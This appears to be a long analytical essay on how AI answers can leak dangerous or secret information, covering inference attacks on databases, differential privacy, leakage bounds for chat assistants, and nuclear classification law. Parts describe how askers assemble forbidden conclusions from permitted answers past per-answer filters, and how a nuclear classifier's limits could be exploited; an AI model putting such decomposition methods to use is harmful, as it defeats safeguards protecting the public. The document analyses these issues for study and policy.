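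They also described a "Goldilocks zone" of people who gain most from a publication because they can apply the knowledge but couldn't have discovered it. Experts could have found the result without help, and complete beginners can't use it. A question-answering system probably widens this zone at the lower end, because it can explain a paper in simpler words and keep answering questions until the reader understands.

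A chatbot's answer is also worse for defenders than a publication. Publishing a flaw alerts the company that can fix it, but the company learns nothing if an attacker asks a chatbot about the flaw in private. Anyone else would have to ask the chatbot to get the same answer.

Even the software case looks weaker than it did in 2020. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Oracle's Gambit* that a defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it, release it and wait for people to install it, while an attacker needs only a working exploit. Researchers give defenders a head start when they warn the software's maker before the public. AI shortens that head start because attackers can use it to find the same flaw independently, and to work backwards from a released patch to an attack in hours instead of the days or weeks it once took.

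A simulation of this race used estimates of what five successive models could do. As both sides moved together from GPT-4o to the much more capable Claude Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34. The defender's score hardly changed, from −13.79 to −13.22, where zero would mean no damage. When the defender had Mythos Preview and the attacker still had the previous model, the defender's score improved to −9.47 and the frequency of attacks fell to 0.26. In the main case, the best policy for the developer was to give defenders about 24 weeks of early access.

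I would not put weight on the 24 weeks, and neither do Landolt and colleagues.

The figure depends on what a delay costs the developer, and they could not find that cost in public data. Their estimates of the models' abilities came from five simulated experts, all played by one language model. They also assumed that the defender has more steps to complete. Still, when they varied the estimates, some period of early access was best in 80% to 95% of runs, depending on which models they compared.

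Others doubt that there is a general answer even within computer security. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do, and concludes that AI will strengthen some and weaken others. The first update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* gives an argument for each side. An attacker needs only one serious flaw while a defender has to fix them all, but most attacks take several steps, and the defender may notice any of them. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) adds that knowledge favours defence only if defenders pay to use it, and many organisations may not. For biology, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions one study that found attackers already have the advantage and that AI may increase it.

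The treasure game therefore overstates the danger of sharing information about a flaw that one company can quickly patch. It understates the danger when a weapon has no defence, because telling both sides then leaves the defender worse off than telling neither.

### Knowing the asker, or giving less

Under Theorem 2, a developer has two ways to protect the defender when attackers and defenders can both use an answer. The first is to stop giving everyone the same advice. A company can vet its users, or encrypt an answer so that only the defender can read it. The AI might also ask a question that a real target could answer more easily than a bully, such as what the coworker has said so far and how it felt. Mattsson and colleagues concede that a bully could invent a reply, and would have reason to if the advice was worth the effort.

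The second option is to give less help. The AI could offer advice that is only approximately right, or answer a safer question. Uppaal and colleagues found that answering a safer question was less risky than answering the original in general terms. Giving less help protects the coworker who never asked, but makes the answer less useful to the one who did. Mattsson and colleagues expect commercial pressure to discourage this, because companies train their models to satisfy requests, and a worried employee who gets only "keep brief notes" can take the same question to a competing AI.

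## Can harmless answers add up to a dangerous one?

A firm with ten employees has a payroll database that reports the total pay of any group but never one person's pay. A clerk asks for the total for all ten and gets £412,000. She then asks for the total for the nine who joined before last month and gets £371,000. The difference, £41,000, is the newest employee's pay, which neither total reveals on its own.

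If an asker can combine answers, putting less into each one may not protect people. The system has to limit what all the answers reveal together, and it may have to refuse a question that would be harmless from anyone who hadn't asked the one before. Database researchers have studied this problem since the 1970s and can describe exactly how it happens and what has to be given up to prevent it. It is less clear how much of their work applies to language models.

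### How totals reveal individuals

Access controls decide who may read which data. The clerk breaks none of them, since she may see both totals. Denning and Denning, in *Data Security*, distinguished access controls from inference controls, which stop people from deducing confidential information by comparing the answers to a carefully designed series of questions. Dobkin, Jones and Lipton, in *Secure Databases*, also warned that a series of questions can compromise a database, and discussed how complex it is to prevent this.

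Refusing questions about small groups does not reliably prevent this. A firm with a hundred employees might refuse any question about fewer than five people. It might also refuse any question about more than ninety-five, because the clerk could subtract that answer from the total for the whole firm. But suppose the legal department has twelve people, only one of them a woman. The clerk asks for the total pay of the department, and then of the men in it. The rule permits groups of twelve and eleven, and the difference is the woman's pay. Denning, Denning and Schwartz showed in *The Tracker* (1979) that questions of this general kind, called trackers, can almost always recover the figures that such a database refuses to give. Many designers had believed that refusing small groups would keep records confidential.

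Every statistic contains small traces of the data behind it, as Denning and Schlorer write in *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases*, and someone who compares enough statistics can work out facts about one person. Adding random errors, or noise, helps. If each payroll total is wrong by a few thousand pounds, subtracting one from another no longer gives an exact salary. But the clerk can repeat her question and average the answers. If the errors are independent, the average of a hundred answers has a typical error a tenth as large as a single answer's. The database could give the same wrong total each time she repeats a question, but then she can ask about other groups that include the same person.

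In 2003 the computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim showed that small errors in a database's answers do little to protect the data. Suppose a database records whether each of 1,000 people has a certain disease. An asker may ask how many people in any group have it, and every answer is within 10 of the true count. The asker then looks for a list of 1,000 yes-or-no entries whose counts are also within 10 of every answer. At least one such list exists, because the true list qualifies.

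Any list that qualifies must be nearly right. Among the people it wrongly marks as ill, the true number of ill people is zero, so the database's answer for that group was at most 10. The list's count for the group must be within 10 of that answer, so the list can wrongly mark at most 20 people as ill. By the same reasoning, it can wrongly mark at most 20 people as healthy. The asker therefore has the correct diagnosis for at least 960 of the 1,000 people.

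This version of the argument needs an answer for every possible group, which is far too many questions. Dinur and Nissim also showed that a manageable number of questions is enough if the errors are well below the square root of the number of people. That square root is about 32 here. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks*, an explainer on this work, quotes a textbook that states this as a law: "Giving overly accurate answers to too many questions will inevitably destroy privacy."

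### A budget for answers

The law doesn't specify how accurate is too accurate, or how many questions are too many. To settle that, researchers needed to define what they were protecting. In 1977, the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that nobody should be able to learn anything about a person from a database that they couldn't learn without it. Dwork (2006), in *Differential Privacy*, showed that this is impossible in general. In her example, a database gives the average heights of women of different nationalities, and somebody knows that a certain person is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. They can then use the database to work out that person's exact height, even if the person isn't in it.

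Dwork therefore proposed a more modest goal, differential privacy, which limits only the extra risk that a person runs by being in the database. The standard definition compares two databases, S and S′, that differ in one person's record. M is the procedure that adds noise and produces an answer, and Y is any set of possible answers:

Pr[M(S) ∈ Y] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(S′) ∈ Y] + δ

The important number is ε, while δ is a small allowance for failure. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, changing one person's record can make an answer at most 10.5% more likely, so the answer reveals very little about that person. A smaller ε needs more noise. When ε is 0.1, a simple count is typically off by about ten people, an error that makes the count useless in a firm of ten but hardly matters in a city of a million.

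The definition also lets the operator track the total privacy loss over many answers. The simplest method adds the losses, so ten answers with a loss of 0.1 each have a total loss of at most 1.0. A more careful calculation gives a total that grows more slowly, roughly with the square root of the number of answers. The operator sets a limit in advance and stops answering when the total reaches it. The US Census Bureau adopted differential privacy for its 2020 census, largely because it realised that its older methods might be vulnerable to reconstruction.

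### The same accounting for a language model

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) applied this approach to chat assistants in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*. Most tests of a model's safeguards check whether somebody can make it produce a forbidden text. Glukhov and colleagues instead considered a person who works out a forbidden conclusion from permitted answers, so that a filter inspecting each answer has nothing to catch. In tests on 2024 models, they found that permitted answers gave an asker more forbidden information than a common method of attacking the safeguards directly, even with filters in place. However, Glukhov and colleagues add in the 2025 version that experts did not consider the knowledge in the test questions explicitly dangerous. The result is evidence that information can leak past filters, but not that anyone could have built a weapon with it.

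Their measure of information leakage depends on how strongly the asker believes the forbidden answer before and after the exchange:

leakage = p_after × ln(p_after / p_before)

Suppose a museum has moved its paintings to one of ten warehouses and wants to keep thieves from learning which. A thief who knows only this gives the right warehouse a probability of 0.1. He asks an assistant about humidity control, road access and similar matters, and the answers lead him to raise that probability to 0.9. The leakage is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.1), or about 1.98.

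If there were a thousand warehouses, the same kind of questioning might raise his belief from 0.001 to 0.009. This is again a ninefold increase, so a measure based only on the ratio would score both cases the same. But he would still have a 99.1% chance of breaking into the wrong building. Multiplying by p_after accounts for this and gives a leakage of about 0.02.

The multiplication also means that the scores of separate answers need not add up to the score of the whole exchange. Suppose one answer takes the thief from 0.1 to 0.3 and a second takes him from 0.3 to 0.9. The answers score 0.33 and 0.99, a total of 1.32, but the whole exchange scores 1.98. An operator who added the separate scores would underestimate what the thief had learned. The sums are correct only on average, over all the answers the model might have given, and the guarantees that Glukhov and colleagues prove are about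 these averages.

A second oddity is that the score depends on how wrong the asker was at first. Two thieves who are now 90% sure of the right warehouse are equally dangerous to the museum. But if one started at 10% and the other, misled by a rumour, started at 0.1%, the leakage is 1.98 for the first and 6.12 for the second. *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* (2025) makes a related criticism of older measures, which use a person's belief both to predict their actions and as the baseline for judging their success. It proposes separating these two uses.

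Leakage also differs from uplift because it doesn't account for what the asker could have learned elsewhere. If a local newspaper has printed the warehouse's address, an assistant that repeats it leaks as much as it would if the address were secret.

### What twenty questions can reveal

To guard against a series of questions, an operator sets an allowance, the most that any one question may leak on average, whoever asks it. For k questions, Glukhov and colleagues proved this bound:

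total leakage ≤ k × allowance per question + dependence between answers

The dependence term measures how closely each answer is related to the earlier ones in ways that the forbidden fact does not explain. It is zero if the forbidden fact alone determines every answer, or if the answers are independent once we know that fact. In those cases, twenty questions can leak at most twenty times as much as one.

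The payroll database shows what happens when the dependence term is large. The clerk learns nothing about the tenth person's pay from the total for nine people, and little from the total for ten, because the clerk doesn't know what the other nine earn. But the two totals share nine salaries, which makes the term so large that the bound guarantees nothing useful. An operator who counted only the leakage from each answer would see almost none, even though the clerk could get the exact figure by subtracting one total from the other.

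Glukhov and colleagues suggest that the term could be zero if there is a single true value that the model knows and every output follows from it. The payroll totals come from a single true database, but they don't follow from the tenth salary alone. Many dangerous conclusions probably resemble the payroll, since they depend on several separate facts that matter only in combination. The theorem was inspired by work on Pufferfish privacy, a family of guarantees in which the operator specifies the secrets to protect and what an attacker may already believe. *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy* (2026) notes that such guarantees do not in general hold when someone combines several answers, so the difficulty is not unique to language models.

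The theorem also treats the questions as fixed in advance, and the safeguard ignores earlier ones. A real asker reads each answer before deciding what to ask next.

A similar calculation gives the minimum number of questions an attacker needs. According to *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025), reducing the chance of error to a given level takes at least ln(1/error) divided by the leakage per question. For an error of 1% and a leakage of 0.1 per question, the minimum is 46 questions. If each question leaks a tenth as much, it is 460. The paper mostly tested attempts to break a model's rules, but one result probably applies more widely. Showing users the model's reasoning or its word probabilities along with its answers cut the number of queries from thousands to tens.

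### Answering at random

Glukhov and colleagues also described a safeguard that meets the allowance. The system answers some questions normally and returns a blank to the rest, and a random draw decides which. The probability of an answer is

allowance per question / worst-case leakage of a question

or 1, if the fraction is more than 1. Suppose the operator accepts a total leakage of 0.1 over twenty questions, and the dependence term is zero. The allowance per question is then 0.005. If the most revealing question would leak 0.5, the probability is 0.005/0.5, so the system answers 1% of the time.

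Because blanks are given at random, the asker learns nothing about the answer from getting one. This avoids the problem Bostrom raised, that a refusal can itself be a clue. But the guarantee holds only on average. Over twenty questions, an asker has an 18% chance of getting at least one real answer. A single answer may leak 0.5, which is five times the total allowance. This may be acceptable for a museum with one thief, but if a thousand thieves try, about 180 will get an answer.

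The average understates the risk even more when the secret is hard to guess. Someone with no information has a one-in-a-million chance of guessing a six-digit code. Learning it for certain counts as a leakage of ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8. If a system reveals the code 1% of the time, the average leakage is 0.138, slightly above the total allowance in the example. But the asker's chance of having the right code rises from one in a million to about one in a hundred.

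A different measure, maximal leakage, would capture this. It is the natural logarithm of the largest factor by which an answer could improve someone's chance of guessing a secret, or anything about it. The factor here is about 10,000, so the maximal leakage is about 9.2. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) uses maximal leakage to analyse systems that respond to prompts, and cites earlier work on the flaws of mutual information, the standard average measure. Glukhov and colleagues use a variant of mutual information that counts only forbidden conclusions, so their measure probably has the same problem.

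### What it costs honest users

The random safeguard applies to everyone equally, so honest users also get an answer 1% of the time. If a blank answer is worth nothing to them, they get 1% of the value they would get without the safeguard.

That cost belongs to one crude safeguard, but Glukhov and colleagues also proved a limit for any safeguard that keeps leakage within the allowance. What an honest user can learn from an answer is at most the sum of three quantities:

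1. the allowance;
2. whatever the user wants to know that a person with the forbidden knowledge would still not know;
3. whatever the answer does to make people more confident in permitted conclusions.

The limit is the smallest value this sum takes for any forbidden question and any asker the operator has to guard against.

A visitor who wants to know the museum's opening hours has no use for the paintings' location, so the second quantity covers everything she wants to learn, and the limit does not restrict her. A driver who has to deliver a painting wants exactly the forbidden fact, so for him the second quantity is zero. The third quantity counts only confidence in the other nine warehouses, which is no use to him. He needs ln(10), or about 2.3, units of information to go from complete ignorance to certainty, and the allowance in the example is 0.005.

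The burden is therefore small for people whose questions don't involve the forbidden knowledge, and very large for people whose legitimate work requires it. In biology and computer security, the people who need it include many of the defenders a company would most like to help.

The theorem sets only an upper limit and does not guarantee that the visitor will get her answer. If the operator applied the random safeguard to every question, the visitor would get a blank 99 times out of 100. To avoid this, the operator would have to apply the safeguard only to questions that bear on the paintings. That would require recognising them, and the thief's questions about humidity control would be easy to miss.

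### What the operator has to know in advance

The payroll firm can easily list the facts it wants to protect, one salary for each employee. Glukhov and colleagues likewise assume a set of forbidden questions and, for each one, a set of forbidden answers, such as all texts that contain working malware. The guarantee does not cover a dangerous method that nobody thought to list. To write the list, experts must also gather in one place the knowledge that the operator wants to keep apart.

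The operator also has to assume something about what askers already believe, and this is probably the harder requirement. Suppose the ten warehouses are in ten different towns, and a guard has told the thief that the paintings are in the town with the country's oldest bridge. The thief asks where the oldest bridge is. The answer raises his belief in the correct warehouse from 0.1 to 1, a leakage of 2.3, so a system that had to guard against him could answer only 0.2% of the time. For almost any fact, we can imagine a thief who needs only that fact to find the paintings. An operator who makes no assumptions about what askers believe can therefore answer almost no questions, for the same reason that Dalenius's goal was impossible.

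Some database researchers accept this and assume that the attacker knows little. *Parallel Composition for Statistical Privacy* (2026) derives limits for a series of questions asked by an attacker who knows how the entries in a database are distributed but not their exact values. That assumption seems reasonable for a stranger looking at hospital records. It is much less safe for a chat assistant, whose users range from schoolchildren to professional chemists, because the users who need only one more fact are among the most worrying.

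Differential privacy avoids the problem, since it holds whatever the attacker already knows. It is strict as a result, and researchers have looked for a weaker definition that would allow more useful answers. Blanc, Pires and Pitassi (2025), in *Differential privacy from axioms*, give a discouraging result. They consider any measure of privacy that meets four conditions:

1. Reordering or relabelling the data does not make an algorithm less private.
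2. An algorithm that reveals almost the whole dataset does not count as private.
3. The loss from many answers grows more slowly than the number of answers.
4. Using more data reduces the loss in proportion.

They prove that every such measure is equivalent to differential privacy, apart from the amount of data it needs. The proof concerns algorithms that learn from random samples, so it applies to a chat assistant only by analogy. It also doesn't cover the bound for language models, because leakage under that bound grows in proportion to the number of questions. But an operator should probably not expect to find a less strict measure whose losses also add up slowly.

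Differential privacy itself is also difficult to apply to dangerous knowledge. Its definition compares two databases that differ in one record. A census has an obvious record for each person, but *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) points out that language has no universal unit of sensitive information. In its example, noise has replaced the name of a medicine in a prompt with a similar one. A reader can't be sure which medicine the patient takes, but can still guess the illness. The paper also notes that differential privacy does not hide information common to all the versions being compared. If a dangerous fact appears in hundreds of textbooks, removing any one of them would leave the fact in the training data.

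Adding noise to answers is also a worse remedy for explanations than for statistics. A census total that is off by ten people is still useful, but an engineer can't use a design with a random error in one dimension.

A budget is easier to apply when the operator knows exactly where the secret is. *Answer-Only Disclosure* (2026) describes a system that uses a private document to answer questions. Each answer has a budget measured in nats, units of information based on natural logarithms. As the system writes, it limits how much the document can change the probability of each next word, and deducts that change from the budget. A budget of 4 nats keeps the chance that a reader guesses a six-digit code at or below 0.34. But the budgets of separate answers about the same document add up. Four answers total 16 nats, more than the 13.8 nats in the code, so the guarantee no longer protects it.

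A company could keep a similar tally for each user and each dangerous subject, if it could recognise the same user from one day to the next. But it would then have to decide what to do when a user's budget ran out. A census bureau can publish its tables and stop, but people expect a chat assistant to keep answering. A lifetime limit on chemistry questions would affect a teacher long before it affected a patient criminal with several accounts.

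Even a perfect account would cover only one company's answers. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) studies systems that each hold a different part of the data, such as one that links customer numbers to names and another that links the same numbers to purchases. Neither system holds the sensitive fact of what a named person bought, but anyone who questions both can work it out. Governments worry about the same effect, called compilation, when harmless documents together reveal a secret. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), cited by Glukhov and colleagues, found that people can complete some malicious tasks by combining a capable language model with a weaker one that has fewer safeguards. If three companies each allow a leakage of 0.1, a person who uses all three may get 0.3, plus whatever the answers reveal in combination. No company can measure that additional leakage, because it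 doesn't know what the others have told that person.

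## Could a system reveal secrets it was never told?

The payroll clerk could work out a colleague's salary because the database already held it. A language model might give away a fact that nobody put into it. Suppose a navy wants to hide the day on which a ship will sail, and a chat assistant gives the right day to anyone who asks. The model could have got the date in three ways:

1. A leak. Somebody posted the sailing order online, and the developer collected it with the rest of the training text.
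2. Compilation. A caterer mentioned a large delivery, the harbour announced a road closure, and a sailor's sister wrote about a farewell dinner. The model put these together.
3. Derivation. The model worked out from the tide tables and the ship's published dimensions that it could leave the harbour on only one morning that month.

The answer is the same in each case. But while a developer can try to remove a leaked order from the training text, few people would want an assistant trained without tide tables.

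Under *Executive Order 13526*, the 2009 presidential order that governs most classified information in the United States, a leak does not automatically declassify information. A model that learned the sailing order from a public website may therefore be repeating something that is still legally secret, even though anyone can read it online. Compilation and derivation are harder cases, because there may be no secret document until the model answers.

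Some models will contain secrets by design. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, companies such as OpenAI and xAI would train models on military secrets in accredited data centres. Previously, models could read such data but not learn from it. The owner of such a model knows that it holds secrets and has to control who may question it.

### What models infer about people

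Much of the public evidence that models can infer unstated facts concerns private individuals. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for attributes such as age, income and location. GPT-4's first guess was right about 85% of the time. For example, it named Melbourne as the location of a commenter who complained about waiting at a junction for a "hook turn", an unusual way of turning across traffic for which the city is known.

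A guess counted as "right" if it matched the judgement of people who had read the comments, since the researchers did not ask the users themselves. The model could therefore do what a patient human reader could do, at about a hundredth of the cost. That still matters a great deal for privacy. When studying someone's comments takes an hour, almost no stranger will bother, so most people's comments are safe.

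Later work extended this to pictures and to names. In *Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models*, Tömekçe, Vero and colleagues (2024) found that the best model inferred personal attributes from ordinary photographs with 77.6% accuracy. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) matched accounts that belonged to the same person. At best, their system found 68% of the true matches, and 90% of the matches it proposed were correct. The best method without a language model found almost none of them.

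These results don't carry over directly to state secrets. People leave traces of their lives all over the internet, but governments try to keep their secrets off it. Designing a weapon also takes a long series of calculations that one bad mistake can ruin, whereas one good clue is enough to guess someone's city.

An official told the Associated Press that Anthropic's Mythos model had found weaknesses in highly secure US government systems within hours (*Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, 2026). Senator Mark Warner had told a hearing that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems", but the official said that finding the weaknesses did not mean it could exploit them in that time. Presumably nobody had told Mythos about these flaws, so it discovered sensitive facts for itself. However, it did so in a test that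 Anthropic ran with US intelligence agencies, and somebody asking questions from home can't give a model the same systems to examine.

### When public facts become secret together

Executive Order 13526 lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal an association or relationship that no single item reveals, and if that association or relationship meets the order's usual tests for secrecy. A naval officer's file listing the caterer's delivery, the road closure and the farewell dinner could be classified, even though all three items came from public websites.

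The order covers only information that the federal government owns, produces or controls, according to The IT Law Wiki's summary. If a journalist compiled the same list from the same three posts, the order would not make it classified. The same seems true if a commercial chat assistant compiled it for a private user. But if the naval officer used the assistant to write the file, the government would have produced it and could classify it.

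Classification under the order also requires an authorised official to determine that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security. A chat assistant constantly combines public facts in new ways, and no official reviews the results. So the order lets the government protect its own compilations but does little about anyone else's.

### Information that is "born secret"

Nuclear weapons come under a different and much broader law. Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act in 1946 and, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Security Classification of Information*, kept the strict controls of the wartime bomb project. The Act calls the protected information Restricted Data. As the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* sets out, the 1954 version covers all data on

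1. designing, making or using atomic weapons;
2. producing the "special nuclear material" that makes such weapons possible;
3. using that material to generate energy.

The only exception is information that the government has declassified or removed from the category. The statute, as published on govinfo, requires officials to review the rest continuously and decide what they can release "without undue risk". Such releases allow textbooks to cover reactor physics.

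The definition of Restricted Data does not specify who produced the data. Zhang and Henderson, in *AI "Born Secret"?*, explain that most information becomes secret when an official classifies it, but Restricted Data is secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person is a Princeton undergraduate working alone. Their example closely resembles a real case from 1976, when John Aristotle Phillips, a physics student at Princeton, designed a nuclear weapon on paper from public information and the government classified his work.

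The Act punishes people who communicate Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States, or with reason to believe that somebody will use it to do so. It does not punish people for simply having such an idea. The Attorney General can also ask a court to stop a person who is about to break the law, as the government tried to do with a magazine in 1979.

### The hydrogen bomb article

Howard Morland, a writer for *The Progressive*, wanted to explain how a hydrogen bomb works. He gathered public material and interviewed scientists and Department of Energy employees, then wrote an article that revealed a little-known idea in physics. The department sued to stop the magazine from printing it. Government lawyers accepted that the science was public, but made a compilation argument against a text the government had not written, saying that it set out concepts "never heretofore disclosed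 in conjunction with one another".

Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction, which held up publication while the case went on. He doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb takes large-scale industry and many skilled people. But he thought it might help a medium-sized country develop one faster by steering it away from approaches that don't work. In effect, he judged that the uplift was small for most readers and possibly serious for a few.

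In September 1979 a newspaper in Madison printed a letter with information similar to that in Morland's article. The letter's author had taken up the subject because of the lawsuit. The government then dropped the case before an appeals court could rule, and the magazine published the article that November.

The secret in this case seems to have been protected largely by the effort needed to piece it together. Once one writer had done so, a court could delay him but could not stop others from doing the same, and they could learn from the lawsuit where to look. Bostrom warned against clumsy suppression because it can backfire in this way.

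The case is imperfect evidence about compilation, though. Morland talked to insiders, and someone who asks an expert a direct question can learn from a pause or a change of subject. The case also didn't test whether anyone could build anything with the article's help.

### The Nth Country Experiment

The Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons for the US government, had begun a cleaner test in 1964. American officials were then worried about which country would get the bomb next, and called it the "Nth country". The laboratory asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a nuclear weapon using only public sources. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified documents, has collected what the government has released about the project.

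The physicists could use the open literature and the laboratory's computers, but had to avoid all contact with classified information. They could communicate with their supervising committee only in writing, to prevent the kind of hints that Morland might have picked up. James Frank, the weapons designer who edited their report, described these hints as "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions".

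Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. By April 1967, after about three person-years of work, Dobson and Selden had a final design detailed enough for a machine shop to make. They didn't know whether it would work until after their last briefing at Livermore, when Frank told them it would have exploded with roughly the force of the Hiroshima bomb.

The physicists received security clearances at the start, even though they were meant to see no secrets. They needed the clearances because, under the born-secret rule, any weapon design they came up with would be secret as soon as it existed. The Department of Energy still withholds most of the substance of their reports, including the list of public works they read. Each work is, or was, available in a library, but the list would show a newcomer which ones matter. Bostrom called this an attention hazard.

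The experiment is good evidence that a basic design stayed secret because working it out took skill and time. Two or three able people could do it without the missing documents if they worked for long enough. If a machine could do the same work in an afternoon, most of the protection that came from the effort required would disappear.

But these physicists were unusual, and when somebody asked Frank whether any three physicists could have done it, he suggested not. The laboratory hired selectively, especially for postdoctoral positions, and these three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. Unlike the scientists of the wartime project, they also knew that a bomb was possible and had two decades of published research to draw on.

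Dobson and Selden also built nothing. They estimated in their report that a plant to produce the nuclear material would cost about $60 million at the prices of the time, plus about $10 million a year for fuel and several hundred staff. The National Security Archive considers access to this material the most significant barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons. Frank thought stolen blueprints would convey only some basic facts, because knowledge and understanding are much harder to pass on. The Archive connects his remark with tacit knowledge, the skill people acquire through practice and working beside experts. A chat assistant could perhaps have shortened Dobson and Selden's three years of work, but it's much less clear how it would have helped with the plant.

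### What the law may mean for a model

Zhang and Henderson apply this to AI. They write that a model's output may well communicate Restricted Data if it contains instructions for a nuclear weapon, even if the model assembled them from public sources. They see "a high chance" of liability in that case, and note that officials could subpoena the developer to examine a model's outputs.

That estimate looks too confident because it relies heavily on the *Progressive* case, in which one trial judge issued a temporary order that no higher court reviewed. Zhang and Henderson say the decision is not binding. No court appears to have decided whether the born-secret rule is compatible with freedom of speech when a private person has worked only from public material.

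The intent requirement may protect developers less than it seems to. Once Judge Warren had found the article potentially harmful, he largely assumed that the publishers had reason to expect harm. Zhang and Henderson suggest that a court could treat a developer the same way, especially one that had warned of the danger in advance. Anthropic, for example, wrote in October 2024 that it believed AI was substantially closer to posing real nuclear and biological risks than it had been a year before. This gives companies a reason not to test their models or publish their concerns, because doing so produces evidence against them, and a company that never tests can say it didn't know about the danger.

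It's also unclear whether an answer must be correct to count as Restricted Data. The Act covers all data "concerning" weapon design, and Dobson and Selden's work was secret before they knew their design would explode. A useless design that a chatbot presents confidently might therefore qualify.

Zhang and Henderson argue that if people can retrieve nuclear secrets from an open-weight model's published parameters, then the parameters themselves, or the part of them that encodes the secrets, may be born secret. With a closed model, the company can filter the outputs, so perhaps only certain outputs would be secret.

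They want the government to publish clear thresholds and give smaller developers a formal way to have their models tested, because informal conversations with officials work only for a few large companies. They also warn that the Act may override state laws on the same subject. *Governing AI R&D* (2025) goes further in one respect by treating the Act as a precedent for classifying AI research itself.

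Zhang and Henderson end by suggesting that if an average person can use a model that reconstructs nuclear secrets, governments might do better to act on later steps in building a weapon than on the information. The Livermore cost estimates support this, at least for nuclear weapons. Relying on later steps would be much harder for weapons whose materials are cheap, or for attack code, which needs no materials.

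### A filter made with people who know the secrets

A company can't easily keep nuclear secrets out of its system's answers, because it isn't allowed to know what they are. Anthropic tried to get round this by working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that looks after American nuclear weapons. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), officials first questioned Claude in a top-secret environment in April 2024. The model was Claude 3 Sonnet, which is now several generations old.

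After a year of this, the two sides built a classifier, a separate model that labels nuclear conversations as harmless or worrying. Anthropic describes the work in these steps:

1. NNSA staff wrote a list of signs that a conversation might concern weapons development rather than energy, medicine or policy. They wrote it at a level of classification that allowed them to share it with the company.
2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
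3. NNSA supplied example prompts, and Anthropic used them to generate hundreds of artificial test cases.
4. Anthropic ran the classifier on the tests, and NNSA checked whether its labels were right.
5. Anthropic adjusted the classifier and repeated the cycle.

The officials could help because they could describe warning signs without revealing secrets. A bank can likewise teach its cashiers to recognise a nervous customer with an odd cheque without telling them how the vault works. Because the prompts were artificial, Anthropic also did not have to show the government what its customers had written.

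In the test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the worrying prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that 96.2% of the classifier's labels were right overall. Together, these figures imply that about 73% of the test prompts were worrying, a far higher share than in real use.

The perfect score on harmless prompts is weaker evidence than it looks. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the test used just over 300 prompts, of which about 80 must have been harmless. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3% of harmless prompts would still have about a one-in-twelve chance of classifying all 80 correctly. If 100,000 people each asked it a harmless nuclear question, it would flag about 3,000 of them.

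The classifier produced some false positives when Anthropic began running it on some of Claude's real traffic. During a crisis in the Middle East, it flagged people who were only discussing the news. A further step, which summarises several flagged conversations together, classed these as harmless. The classifier also caught members of Anthropic's testing team, who were sending deliberately worrying prompts and didn't know it was running. This is encouraging, but such prompts are probably easier to catch than those of a careful physicist with a cover story.

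Anthropic said it would share the approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. In February 2026, after a dispute over military use of Anthropic's technology, the administration ordered all US agencies to stop using it, according to the Associated Press' *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (2026). Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, quoted an NNSA spokesperson saying that the Department of Energy was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology. The order did not require Anthropic to switch off the classifier, but the classifier's list of warning signs goes out of date as models and users change, and Anthropic can't update it properly without officials who know the secrets.

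### Who can tell whether an answer is secret?

Suppose the classifier flags a conversation in which Claude gave someone a precise figure. An Anthropic employee without a clearance can't tell whether the figure is secret, or even whether it is correct. A government physicist may know both, but if he replies "yes, that's the real number", he has disclosed it. He can safely discuss it only with people with clearances, in a suitable room.

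The user also has difficulty telling a right design from a wrong one, which offers some protection. Dobson and Selden needed Frank to tell them that their design would work, even though they understood it far better than a beginner would understand a design from a chatbot. Someone given both a right and a wrong design may have no way to choose between them without expensive experiments.

Checking every answer is not practical even inside the government. A blog post from Canisius University considers a language model cleared for information up to Secret, and points out that there are too few analysts to check the classification of each answer. A second model, cleared for Top Secret, could check the answers instead. But if it found Top Secret information in one, the first model would have to be classified as Top Secret too, and its users would lose access. The eCFR's *Nuclear Classification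 and Declassification* (2018) sets out procedures for the public to question or appeal the Department of Energy's classification decisions, but a service that answers millions of questions a day could hardly use these procedures for all of them.

For the same reason, outsiders know little about how much today's models could reveal. Anthropic's announcement explains how NNSA staff tested Claude, but not what Claude was able to tell them. In one of the few public remarks on the subject, Siva Rajamanickam of Sandia National Laboratories said in Homeland Security News Wire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model* that commercial models often fall short on the NNSA's questions because they lack the laboratories' data. He was leading a project to train a model on that data, so he had a reason to stress the gap. His remark also concerns the specialised work of a modern weapons laboratory,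 and a model that fails at that work could still manage something as crude as the 1967 design.

A 2026 executive order has since expanded official testing by setting up a voluntary scheme that lets the government examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release. The National Security Agency has taken a key role in the testing, but its deputy director did not say which companies are taking part, according to *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

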